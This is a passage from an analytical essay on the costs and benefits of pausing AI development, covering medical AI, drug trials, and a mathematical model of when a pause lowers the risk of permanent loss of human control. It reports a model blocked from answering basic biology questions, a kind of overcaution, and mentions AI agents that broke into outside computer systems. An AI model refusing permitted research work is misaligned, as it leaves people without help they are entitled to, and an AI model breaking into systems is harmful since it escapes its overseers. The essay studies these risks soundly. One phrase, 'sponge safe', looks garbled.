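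These numbers are for the present fleet, which is growing fast. Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and about 120 million in all their cities in 2025. If a pause set back the whole expansion by a year, and the cars would eventually have levelled off at 2 billion miles a year, the delay would over time lead to about 900 to 6,200 injury crashes that the cars would have prevented. The 2 billion is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many people will want robotaxis. Nobody knows how safe human drivers will be by then either, and carmakers are adding automatic safety features to ordinary cars.

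### A drug found with AI

Rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs AI has helped discover. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. About 5 million people have IPF, and they typically live only three or four years after diagnosis. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to identify a protein worth blocking, called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

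The mid-stage trial enrolled 71 patients for 12 weeks, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The researchers gave 17 a placebo and divided the rest equally among three doses. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 with the placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to a patient at about 80 millilitres.

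The confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres at the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 with the placebo. The difference between the groups, calculated roughly from these intervals, is about 119 millilitres, with a range from −11 to 248. The drug probably helped, but the trial was too small to be sure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 millilitres as a statistically significant improvement over the placebo, but it is the change within the highest-dose group. Using that figure in the formula as an established benefit would overstate the evidence.

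Safety is also uncertain. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0* reports that none of the events in the highest-dose group was related to the treatment. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a statement from the hospital that led the trial, reports no serious safety issues. But it is hard to rule out harm from a group of 18 patients.

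A larger trial should give a better answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first of 320 patients in China, who will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The drug may fail, and nobody has shown that it lengthens lives, so multiplying 5 million patients by the hoped-for benefit would not give a sound estimate of the harm from each year of a pause. Patients also have other treatments. The two established drugs have side effects and only slow the disease, but Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* notes that they are about to lose their patents and become cheaper, which will make them hard to displace.

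A pause on AI might not delay rentosertib at all, because the molecule already exists and the trial mainly needs patients and doctors. A pause would affect drugs that companies have not yet designed. Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to naming a candidate drug. *TechBio 3.0* puts the normal time at three to five years. If Insilico's speed is typical of companies using such tools, losing access to them would add about one and a half to three and a half years to the development of each new drug. But the 18-month figure is Insilico's own, and one success is weak evidence about the average. Trial results also give little reason to expect AI-discovered drugs to succeed more often. AJMC reported in 2025 that they had failed in mid-stage trials about as often as other drugs, and that none had yet passed a final-stage trial.

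### Predicting protein structures

Protein-structure prediction is one of the most celebrated achievements of narrow AI, but it is the hardest of these systems to put into the formula. AlphaFold predicts structures far more accurately than earlier programs, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A protein's structure helps drug designers see where a small molecule might attach. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that, for rentosertib, Insilico's AI used the structure of one part of TNIK to generate molecules that would bond to it and fill a deep pocket nearby.

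But a structure is only one early step towards a medicine. It doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient or whether the drug will damage the liver. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says that structure prediction can support a drug project when the target mostly stays in one shape that a drug can bind to. Many proteins move between several shapes, which makes a single prediction less useful.

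A structure predictor may save a laboratory months of work without getting any particular medicine to patients months sooner, because researchers still have to test the medicine on people. During a pause, scientists would also keep the predictions they already have. Delaying better predictors would surely do some harm, but there is no good way yet to express that harm as lives per year.

### Why the real cost may be lower

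Results from a well-run trial don't always carry over to ordinary clinics. In MASAI, the increase in cancers found was about 20 per cent at an interim stage, when it was not quite statistically significant, and 29 per cent at the end. The European panel cites two other, non-randomised studies of AI in mammography that found increases of 17 and 18 per cent. These still suggest a useful gain, but an estimate of the benefit lost in a pause would probably be too high if it were based on the 29 per cent alone.

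Some systems do harm. Thomas (2025), in *AI & medicine*, describes an algorithm that several American states used to decide how much care disabled people should get at home. In one state, a coding error cut the care of people with cerebral palsy, who could not get it restored until a long court case exposed the mistake. For them, the benefit per person was negative, and delaying the system by a year would have meant a year of proper care. A fair estimate of the benefits lost to a pause has to include harmful systems like this one as well as the successes.

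Thomas also argues that a program that reads scans accurately can't help a patient whose doctor never orders the scan. Almost one in three people with brain tumours sees a doctor at least five times before getting the right diagnosis. For those patients, persuading doctors to take symptoms seriously might save more lives than a better program. Her objection is weaker for mammography, because Sweden regularly invites all women between 40 and 74 for screening, whether or not a doctor suspects anything.

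Adoption is often slow for reasons unrelated to AI policy. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, but the public could not ride in one of its robotaxis until 2020. The MASAI trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, but its researchers had to follow them for two years before they could report on interval cancers. Many Swedish regions have since begun using AI, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that this mainly means adding software to existing computer systems. A hospital that is still waiting for trial results or a new computer system when a pause ends loses nothing from the pause, while one that is ready to start loses all the benefit it would have had during that time.

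The cost of delaying a narrow system also depends on what else people would have done with the money and attention. In *Immortal AI, Mortal Life*, Shim writes that, partly because of excitement about AI, most antibiotic research now screens or designs small molecules, although bacteria quickly become resistant to such drugs. She would rather see more money go to riskier research on new ways of fighting infection. If she is right, the benefit of an AI-designed antibiotic is smaller than it looks, because researchers gave up better research to get it.

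Shim's laboratory develops new treatments for infections, so she has a stake in the argument but also knows the field well. Her point weakens the case against a pause only if the money would move to better research. Investors who could no longer fund AI-designed antibiotics might invest outside medicine, especially since, as Shim acknowledges, companies already struggle to profit from new antibiotics.

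## Do the largest promised benefits need general AI?

A better mammogram reader would help many women, but AI companies promise much more. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, recalls his prediction that superhuman AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so delaying such a cure by a year would mean more than 9 million deaths that it could have prevented. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won’t cure cancer*, Tristan Harris calls this the "invisible graveyard" argument, which holds that anyone who slows AI is letting people die whom faster progress would have saved.

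How much of that loss a pause would cause depends on which kind of AI would produce the cures. Suppose a pause stops general AI but exempts narrow systems, and narrow systems could deliver a share *s* of the benefit on their own. Then, roughly:

deaths per year of delay = 9 million × (1 − *s*)

A year's pause leads to 900,000 additional deaths if *s* is nine-tenths and 8.1 million if it is one-tenth, in which case the exemption achieves very little. Amodei's 95 per cent may be far too optimistic, but the same fraction applies whatever the true benefit is.

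*Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) points out that people who promise a cure have different kinds of AI in mind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means narrow tools such as AlphaFold. Greg Brockman of OpenAI tells the story of a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine. ChatGPT, a general model already on sale, helped him find the right people, machines and techniques, but it didn't make the vaccine. Amodei means a future system built partly by AI repeatedly improving itself.

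Most of the proposed pauses would stop only the system Amodei has in mind. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. So *s* should include the benefits of existing general models as well as narrow ones.

Some of the promised benefits need general AI by definition. Amodei also hopes that powerful AI will reduce poverty, and if the new wealth is to come from cheap labour of every kind, no narrow system can supply that labour. It is less clear whether the medical benefits need general AI, because narrow systems already do some of the work.

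### The case that medicine needs general AI

Soon after the first calls for an AI moratorium in 2023, people worried about its costs argued that an AI able to do everything a researcher does would end the shortage of researchers. About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that good enough medicine could in principle prevent. But there are only tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and every field has dozens of useful problems that nobody is working on. The computers that trained such an AI could then run so many copies that the world might have hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, over a thousand times as many as now. If researchers without AI would have cured cancer by 2200, this workforce might do it within a few years.

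One objection to the labour argument is that a shortage of researchers often isn't what delays new medicines. Scientists designed the COVID vaccines very quickly, and most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing them. Supporters of the argument reply that a few years of trials would hardly matter if AGI brought a cure forward by many decades. If AGI arrived in 2035 and a cure then took five years, patients would have it in 2040 instead of 2200. They also argue that AI labour could speed up production. During the pandemic, they say, 100 million very capable remote workers could have planned the best use of every American factory and lorry, told the people working there what to do next, and trained new staff.

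The reply about dates depends heavily on the choice of 2200 as the year cancer would be cured without AGI. If scientists with narrow tools would cure it by 2060, AGI would bring the cure forward by 20 years instead of 160. The reply about production is a stronger argument for general AI specifically, because a program that predicts proteins can't run a warehouse. Neither reply is necessarily an argument against a pause. Some people accept both and still want to go slowly, because nobody could undo a catastrophe.

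Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives a more detailed account of how AI might speed up biology. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much its extra intelligence would help, much as an economist asks how much extra labour would help. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In biology, the limits are the supply of good data and the time experiments take. Cells need days or weeks to grow, and studies of people can last for decades.

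But Amodei thinks that intelligence is scarce too. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and most of these are new ways of measuring living things or changing them precisely. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once. He guesses that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat them.

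On Amodei's account, narrow tools would not be enough. He envisions a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that AI would only analyse data. He admires AlphaFold, but as a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

Amodei's history of CRISPR is less convincing than it looks because it relies on hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and biologists in the 1980s had no way of knowing which one would turn out to edit genes. If most of these oddities lead nowhere, finding the useful ones takes many experiments as well as a lot of thought. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* made the opposite complaint, that Amodei assumes AI will stop improving when it is only a bit smarter than the smartest people. Amodei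 does expect AI to build better AI, but he thinks each gain in intelligence will help less than the last. If the reader is right, both the cures and the danger might come even faster.

### What general models have contributed so far

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery of the kind Amodei had described. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the discovery as an early result from a biology group the company formed that spring. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, a row of short DNA repeats sits next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one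 for an unknown protein, in an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic says that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the search, and that its own staff only gave the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments.

The company named the system ART. Nobody knows what it does, though early experiments suggest that scientists might be able to program it, as they do CRISPR. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and that Claude appears to have contributed by recognising the repeats and the extra protein.

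Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reported his claim that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNA molecules that go with them more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude had supposedly found on its own. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained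 Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

If Claude learned of the enzymes from Mestre's drafts, the case is not evidence that a general model can make such a discovery. If it didn't, the search was impressive, but the only benefit may be that the enzymes became public sooner than Mestre's group would have published them. Amodei himself said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system.

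General models have produced clearer results in designing proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude 15 target proteins and asking it to design binders, small proteins that stick to a target. Designing binders is often an early step towards a drug. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, or 27 per cent, and puts the usual rate at 10 to 15 per cent. Claude produced at least one working binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic reported the results itself, but two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Scientists had already studied many of the targets extensively, so the success rate on unfamiliar ones could be lower.

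Claude did this by operating existing scientific tools, so the result shows what a general model and specialised software can do together. Anthropic describes a similar combination in Biomni, a Stanford system that lets a Claude-powered agent use hundreds of biology databases and programs. Researchers otherwise spend much of their time choosing between these programs and learning to use them. But specialised systems can also achieve a lot without a chatbot operating them. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes* (2026) reports that a team in Illinois greatly improved industrial enzymes by combining AI with a largely robotic laboratory.

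Whether a pause would have prevented these results depends on when it started. A pause that started now and left existing models in use would not remove the models that designed the binders. An indefinite pause starting in 2023, as Yudkowsky wanted, would have prevented those models from being built, and the world would have gone without whatever Claude has since added to the specialised tools.

### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

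Javorsky's March 2026 essay *AI vs Cancer* begins a step earlier than Amodei does. For any hard problem, she would ask whether a lack of intelligence is what prevents progress and, if so, whether today's AI can already supply what is missing. Javorsky, a doctor, directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, so she has a position to defend, but she is enthusiastic about much of the AI that cancer researchers already use.

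In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?*, Javorsky says that different mutations drive cancer in different patients, and even in different cells of one tumour, so it isn't a single disease with a single possible cure. Doctors also tend to measure people only once they are ill, so there are no records of how their cancers began. She thinks investors are spending too much on computing power and too little on instruments and large, reliable datasets. In *AI can unlock cancer’s complexities*, Zhou (2026), who heads the Cancer Research Institute, similarly complains that laboratories keep their results in separate collections, so no model can learn from them together.

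AlphaFold helps explain why data matters so much. According to Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*, DeepMind had a huge, clean public collection of protein structures to train on. It knew the output should be a three-dimensional shape, and biologists already had ways of checking whether a shape was right. Cancer has no similar collection, and a cure might be anything from a pill to living cells. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cell change over time. AlphaFold also learned from decades of laboratory work, so it is poor evidence that a clever enough machine could do without such work.

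Amodei would answer that a virtual biologist can design the experiments that produce the missing data. That is reasonable, but people or robots still have to carry them out. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology research because it requires many small decisions based on faint signals. Even excellent robots couldn't speed up an experiment that has to wait for a monkey to age.

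One of Javorsky's arguments could support either side. *AI vs Cancer summary* notes that biomedical knowledge has grown exponentially while cancer mortality and American drug approvals have stayed largely flat. This might mean that a lack of knowledge was never the obstacle, or that scientists now publish far more than anyone can read and connect. In the second case, a general model that could read everything would be very useful.

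Pierson does not expect AI to cure cancer soon, though she has more reason than most to want Amodei to be right. She carries a mutation that puts her at high risk of cancer, and had her ovaries removed by 35. At 40, carriers have a one in four risk of breast cancer, and her mother developed it at 45. Pierson argues that AI does best in fields like chess, where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely, whereas experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She also thinks scientists have barely begun to use the AI they have.

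Her conclusion doesn't depend only on that forecast. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result, but she thinks society is moving too fast to handle the other results. In a passage that Transformer quotes, she says, "I will wait a little longer for a cure." Her willingness to wait is strong evidence of sincerity, but it can't settle the question for a patient with only months to live.

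Pierson also gives an example of how a general model's dangers can reduce its benefits even without a pause. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions because it feared that people might use the model to develop bioweapons. For a time, this made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors.

If Javorsky is right, pausing general AI would delay fewer benefits than Amodei's forecast implies. But exempting narrow AI from the pause would also preserve fewer benefits, because a protein predictor can't supply missing patient records or pay for treatment. Her argument supports a lower estimate of AI's total benefit at least as clearly as it supports a higher estimate of the share that narrow systems can deliver.

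### Where the time goes in developing a drug

A new drug has to pass through several stages before it helps anyone, and AI could shorten some far more than others. The table's entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Stage | What a narrow tool could shorten | What a general model could add | What neither could shorten much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Searching genetic and protein data | Connecting findings from different fields | Testing in cells and animals whether the target matters |
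| Designing a molecule | Predicting shapes and proposing candidates | Running many design tools without an expert | Making the molecule and testing it |
| Trials | Finding early signs that a drug works | Planning and paperwork | Waiting to see whether patients live longer |
| Approval | Very little | Preparing and checking the application | Regulators' decisions about acceptable risk |
| Delivery | Detecting disease earlier | Administration for clinics and patients | Prices, insurance and shortages of staff |

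#### Choosing a target

A drug's target is what it acts on in the body, usually a protein. Insilico's specialised software found the target for its lung drug, so this stage doesn't always need a general model. The hard part is knowing whether acting on the target will help a patient. Before a breast tumour spreads, for example, it releases chemical signals that prepare other organs for the cancer, so studying the breast alone would miss part of the disease. A system that could combine research on blood, bone and the immune system might choose better targets than one trained on a single kind of data. This is probably the best argument for general AI in medicine, but there is little evidence yet that general models choose better targets.

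#### Designing a molecule

Narrow tools are strongest here, as Insilico's short route from target to candidate suggests. They also have plenty left to do. Research that Demsas links to estimates that drugs can't act on about 85 per cent of proteins. Researchers know that two of these proteins, p53 and c-Myc, are important in many cancers, and have spent decades trying to find drugs for them. They mainly lack a molecule, so a better design program might produce a large benefit without general AI.

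But a program that could do that might not be sponge safe, because people could also use it to design something harmful. The more of the benefits Amodei forecasts that narrow biology models could deliver, the more carefully governments would have to control them.

#### Trials

Faster design shortens only part of patients' wait for a new drug, because each drug still has to go through trials. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four to find the target and molecule and six for trials and approval. If AI did the first four years' work instantly, the drug would still take six years, so it would arrive less than twice as fast.

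Amodei can reply that he is forecasting the number of discoveries per year, not how long each one takes. If ten times as many good drugs entered trials each year, ten times as many could come out six years later. But that would take about ten times as many patients and trial staff, unless trials became smaller. If narrow tools could already fill every available trial with promising molecules, a general model that designed more of them would add nothing until someone ran more trials.

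He does expect trials to become smaller, because he thinks much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics support him. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect needs about this many patients:

patients in each group = 16 ÷ (effect size)²

The effect size is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A trial needs 400 patients in each group to detect an effect of 0.2, but only 25, a sixteenth as many, if the drug works four times as well and the effect is 0.8.

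But a trial with fewer patients isn't always shorter. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that making a drug more likely to work doesn't speed up the process of proving that it works. If researchers want to know whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. For a disease that kills most patients within months, they would see much sooner that a very good drug works.

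Teslo and Amodei both want better biomarkers, measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood that show early whether a drug is working. AI could help find them, but it would have to learn from trials that run at the present speed, so this improvement would come slowly at first whether the AI was narrow or general. General models can already help reduce paperwork. Demsas links to reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk uses Claude for this.

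The greatest saving might come from fewer drug failures. If AI raised the success rate from one drug in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. Mid-stage trials have not yet shown this kind of improvement.

#### Approval and delivery

Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they should have done it in about two. A general model might help a company write its application or help officials check one. But governments could shorten approval without new AI, and they may reasonably keep some delay to catch harmful drugs.

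Amodei is more optimistic about delivery, because he thinks medicines generally reach people once they exist. Hepatitis C is a counterexample. According to the figures Demsas links to, the best drugs cure about 95 per cent of patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. If the other third all took the drugs, about 32 per cent of patients would be cured. A perfect new drug that reached the same people would raise this to 33 per cent, while giving everyone the existing drugs would raise it to 95 per cent. For this disease, better insurance and follow-up would help many more people than a better drug, whether a narrow tool or a superintelligence designed it.

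### What evidence would settle the matter

The most direct test would vary intelligence and data separately. Researchers could give an older and a newer general model the same cancer data, then give the older model much more high-quality data, and compare how many predictions prove correct in the laboratory in each case. If the newer model did far better than the older one on the same data, that would be good evidence for Amodei's view that intelligence is scarce. If the extra data improved the predictions much more than switching to the newer model did, Javorsky would have the better case.

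Scientists could compare narrow and general AI by giving a team of experts and a general agent the same design tools, budget and unfamiliar targets. The binder results come close to this, but a fair contest would measure how long each took and whether the molecules worked in animals. To test claims of discovery, a laboratory could use data that nobody had published or shown to any model, and keep complete logs of the agent's actions. This would avoid most of the dispute between Anthropic and Mestre.

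The evidence that matters most to patients would take much longer to gather. Researchers would need to follow about 200 drugs chosen with AI and 200 chosen without it to detect reliably that AI had raised the success rate of new drugs from one in ten to two in ten. Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market.

Disappointing results from today's models might not change many minds, because an optimist can always say that the next model will do better. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who otherwise expects AI to transform the world, told Demsas that she doubts it will do the same for cancer, because language models are good at tasks where someone can check the answer and cancer research is full of tasks where nobody can. A pause that left existing models in use would show how much scientists can do with them after several years of learning to use them, but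 not what a more capable model would have found.

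## What does slowing buy, and could it raise the risk?

A pause on general AI might delay some cures, so its supporters have to say what people would get in return. They hope for a lower chance of catastrophe, but that depends on what people do with the extra time. If a company stopped for a year, did nothing and then built the same system in the same way, the system would be just as dangerous.

### What people could do with the time

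Safety researchers could use a pause to look for ways to give AI the goals its developers intend, to understand what happens inside it and to test it for dangerous abilities. Amodei's hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends mainly on this work.

Governments could use the time gained by slowing AI to hire experts, write rules and train inspectors. But Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments can prepare without a slowdown. Under their proposal, a government would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently if the need became clear. Society would give up much less this way than with a pause, provided that governments can learn as fast as companies improve their models.

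States could also use a pause to reach an agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI. A treaty would need such tools, because no country will trust a limit on training that it can't check.

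The best time for a pause depends on which of these uses matters most. People who debated the question in 2023 distinguished between simple, surgical and regulatory pauses. A simple pause stops work for a fixed period, like the six months in the Future of Life Institute's letter. It is easy to explain, but a six-month pause may not delay anything if companies need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway.

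A surgical pause starts shortly before AI becomes dangerous, so that researchers can study models very similar to the dangerous ones. It lasts no longer than the leading developers' lead over less careful rivals. If the rivals were two years behind, the leaders could stop for slightly less than two years. But the leaders may not know how far behind the rivals are, or recognise when AI is about to become dangerous.

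A regulatory pause lasts until institutions are ready to oversee AI. For example, a new agency might quickly approve small systems, such as mammogram readers, and closely examine the most capable ones. But nobody can predict how long it will take to build a good agency. Elmore's pause could last even longer, since she wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before they continue.

### Why an early month is worth more than a late one

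In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to work out when a pause helps most. The model covers an AI laboratory's progress from the point where AI can do all of software engineering to the point where it beats the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and studying safety.

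The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control, and it can come about in two ways. State hazard is the danger of running a model that already exists, which builds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of creating a more capable model. It depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

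Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under a strict safety regime. He treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk to 40 per cent. At that productivity, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The fall from 75 to 40 per cent is therefore an assumption of the model, not evidence that pauses work, but the model can still show how different pauses compare.

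It does this by asking what one more month of waiting achieves:

value of a month = (safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of waiting

Gan adds up the monthly dangers to get a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to *H* = 1.386. At the start, a month of research adds 0.086 to safety knowledge, while running the existing model for another month adds only about 0.002 to the danger. The month's net benefit is therefore 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117.

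A month's pause is worth less later in development for two reasons. The laboratory's current AI system has become more dangerous, so waiting is riskier, and less development remains that the new knowledge could help make safer. Both changes happen late and fast. In the model, AI makes half of its capability gains in the last three months, which also contain three-quarters of the danger. From month 15.9 on, a pause makes catastrophe more likely because the danger of waiting exceeds the benefit.

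The result depends heavily on what the laboratory does with its computing power during the pause. The laboratory normally devotes half to capability, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. The table compares three ways of using the half that a pause frees. The 0.057 and 57 per cent are calculated from Gan's formulas, and the other figures are his.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Value of the first month | When a pause starts to do harm | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start |
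|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Half the usual speed | 0.057 | Month 14.8 | 57 per cent |
| Safety keeps its usual 5 per cent | Usual speed | 0.117 | Month 15.9 | 40 per cent |
| The freed half moves to safety | 2.16 times the usual speed | 0.255 | Month 16.7 | 15 per cent |

The last column assumes that the laboratory later returns to its original pace of AI development. In that case, moving the freed computing power to safety cuts the risk by 60 percentage points, while giving everything to customers cuts it by only 18. Safety research gets 11 times as much computing power but progresses only about twice as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

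Late pauses do harm in this model because the laboratory keeps running its newest AI system while it waits. If it switched the system off, waiting would add no state hazard, and even a late pause would help. That is a good reason for a late pause to cover deployment, as Elmore wants, at least for the most dangerous systems.

### What a regulator could promise

A government might want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that the pause will be too short for a rival to overtake. In Gan's example, the final model would pose about 57 times the permitted risk without any safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, that would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes,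 no policy could keep both promises.

He also describes a policy that keeps them if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. The laboratory spends a year on safety alone, then follows its original path to more capable AI. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the original path needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the laboratory gives the rest to safety. If research is 69 per cent as productive as he assumes, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8 per cent.

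Customers would get nothing from the laboratory for 30 months and would lose 13 per cent of the value of its services over five years. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler version would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 per cent, but customers would still lose about half the value in the first two years. These losses would fall on people who use general models.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If it removes none, slowing down can increase the risk. In Gan's example, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power and stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory runs each dangerous model for longer during development.

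The starting figure of 75 per cent is also much higher than many estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 per cent. A lower figure would make each month of delay less valuable. But if safety research were equally productive, a pause would start to do harm in the same month, because the benefit and the danger of waiting would shrink in the same proportion.

### Would researchers have only weak models to study?

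Critics of a pause argue that safety research works by trial and error. Researchers build a system, see how it misbehaves and correct it, and a pause would prevent them from doing this with more capable systems. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general system to experiment on and mostly wrote theory, much of which the critics consider useless or misleading for modern AI.

A pause now would not take researchers back to those years. It would give them more time to study the agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026, before newer models replaced them. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models that nobody has built yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a later pause could be more valuable for this reason.

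In Gan's model, a pause at the start would still be best even if research on the final models were three times as productive as research on the first. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If half of it no longer applied by the end, and research still became three times as productive, the best time to start would be just after month nine. A year's pause starting then would cut the risk by about 48 points, compared with 45 if it began at once. So a surgical pause may be best, but in this example starting at once would reduce the risk by only three points less, while starting too late could do harm.

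However, the model's "start" is the moment when AI can already do all of software engineering. The model doesn't cover pauses that begin years earlier, so the critics could be right that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

### Would AI jump ahead when the pause ended?

If a pause restricts training but lets chips improve, developers will have much more computing power when the pause ends. This unused power is called a hardware overhang. The critics used a trend in which the chip power available at a given price doubled every two and a half years, a rate that would increase it 16-fold in ten years. Developers could then train a far more capable model in one step, instead of improving AI gradually and correcting mistakes along the way.

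McAleese (2022) adds in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that cheap, powerful chips would let more organisations build superintelligence. Some would be too small to afford safety teams, and having many developers would make it harder for them to agree on precautions.

Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the pause in stages, as long as they kept to the schedule when companies and voters demanded faster progress. They could also restrict chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would. But chip controls are the part of that treaty most likely to hold back large narrow models, so using them to prevent a jump in general AI could further delay medical advances.

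Faster progress after a pause isn't always more dangerous. Gan considers a year's pause at the start in which nobody learns anything about safety. Afterwards, the laboratory uses its extra computing power to develop AI faster. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points because the laboratory spends less time running each dangerous model before the period ends. But Gan assumes that creating a more capable model quickly is no more dangerous than creating it slowly. If researchers in a hurry skip tests or miss warnings, which seems likely, the faster progress could add more danger than it removes.

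### Would the work move to less careful developers?

A pause in one country would not stop AI development in others. Researchers could take jobs abroad or rent foreign computers, and rival governments might invest more in AI while they had a chance to catch up. Within the country that paused, the companies most worried about safety would probably comply most fully, while others looked for loopholes.

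The risk of a rival overtaking the leading country depends on how long the pause lasts. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the leader would still be ahead after a pause of a few months, but a five-year pause in one country would let the rival build the dangerous systems first unless it agreed to stop too. Governments could avoid this by negotiating a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

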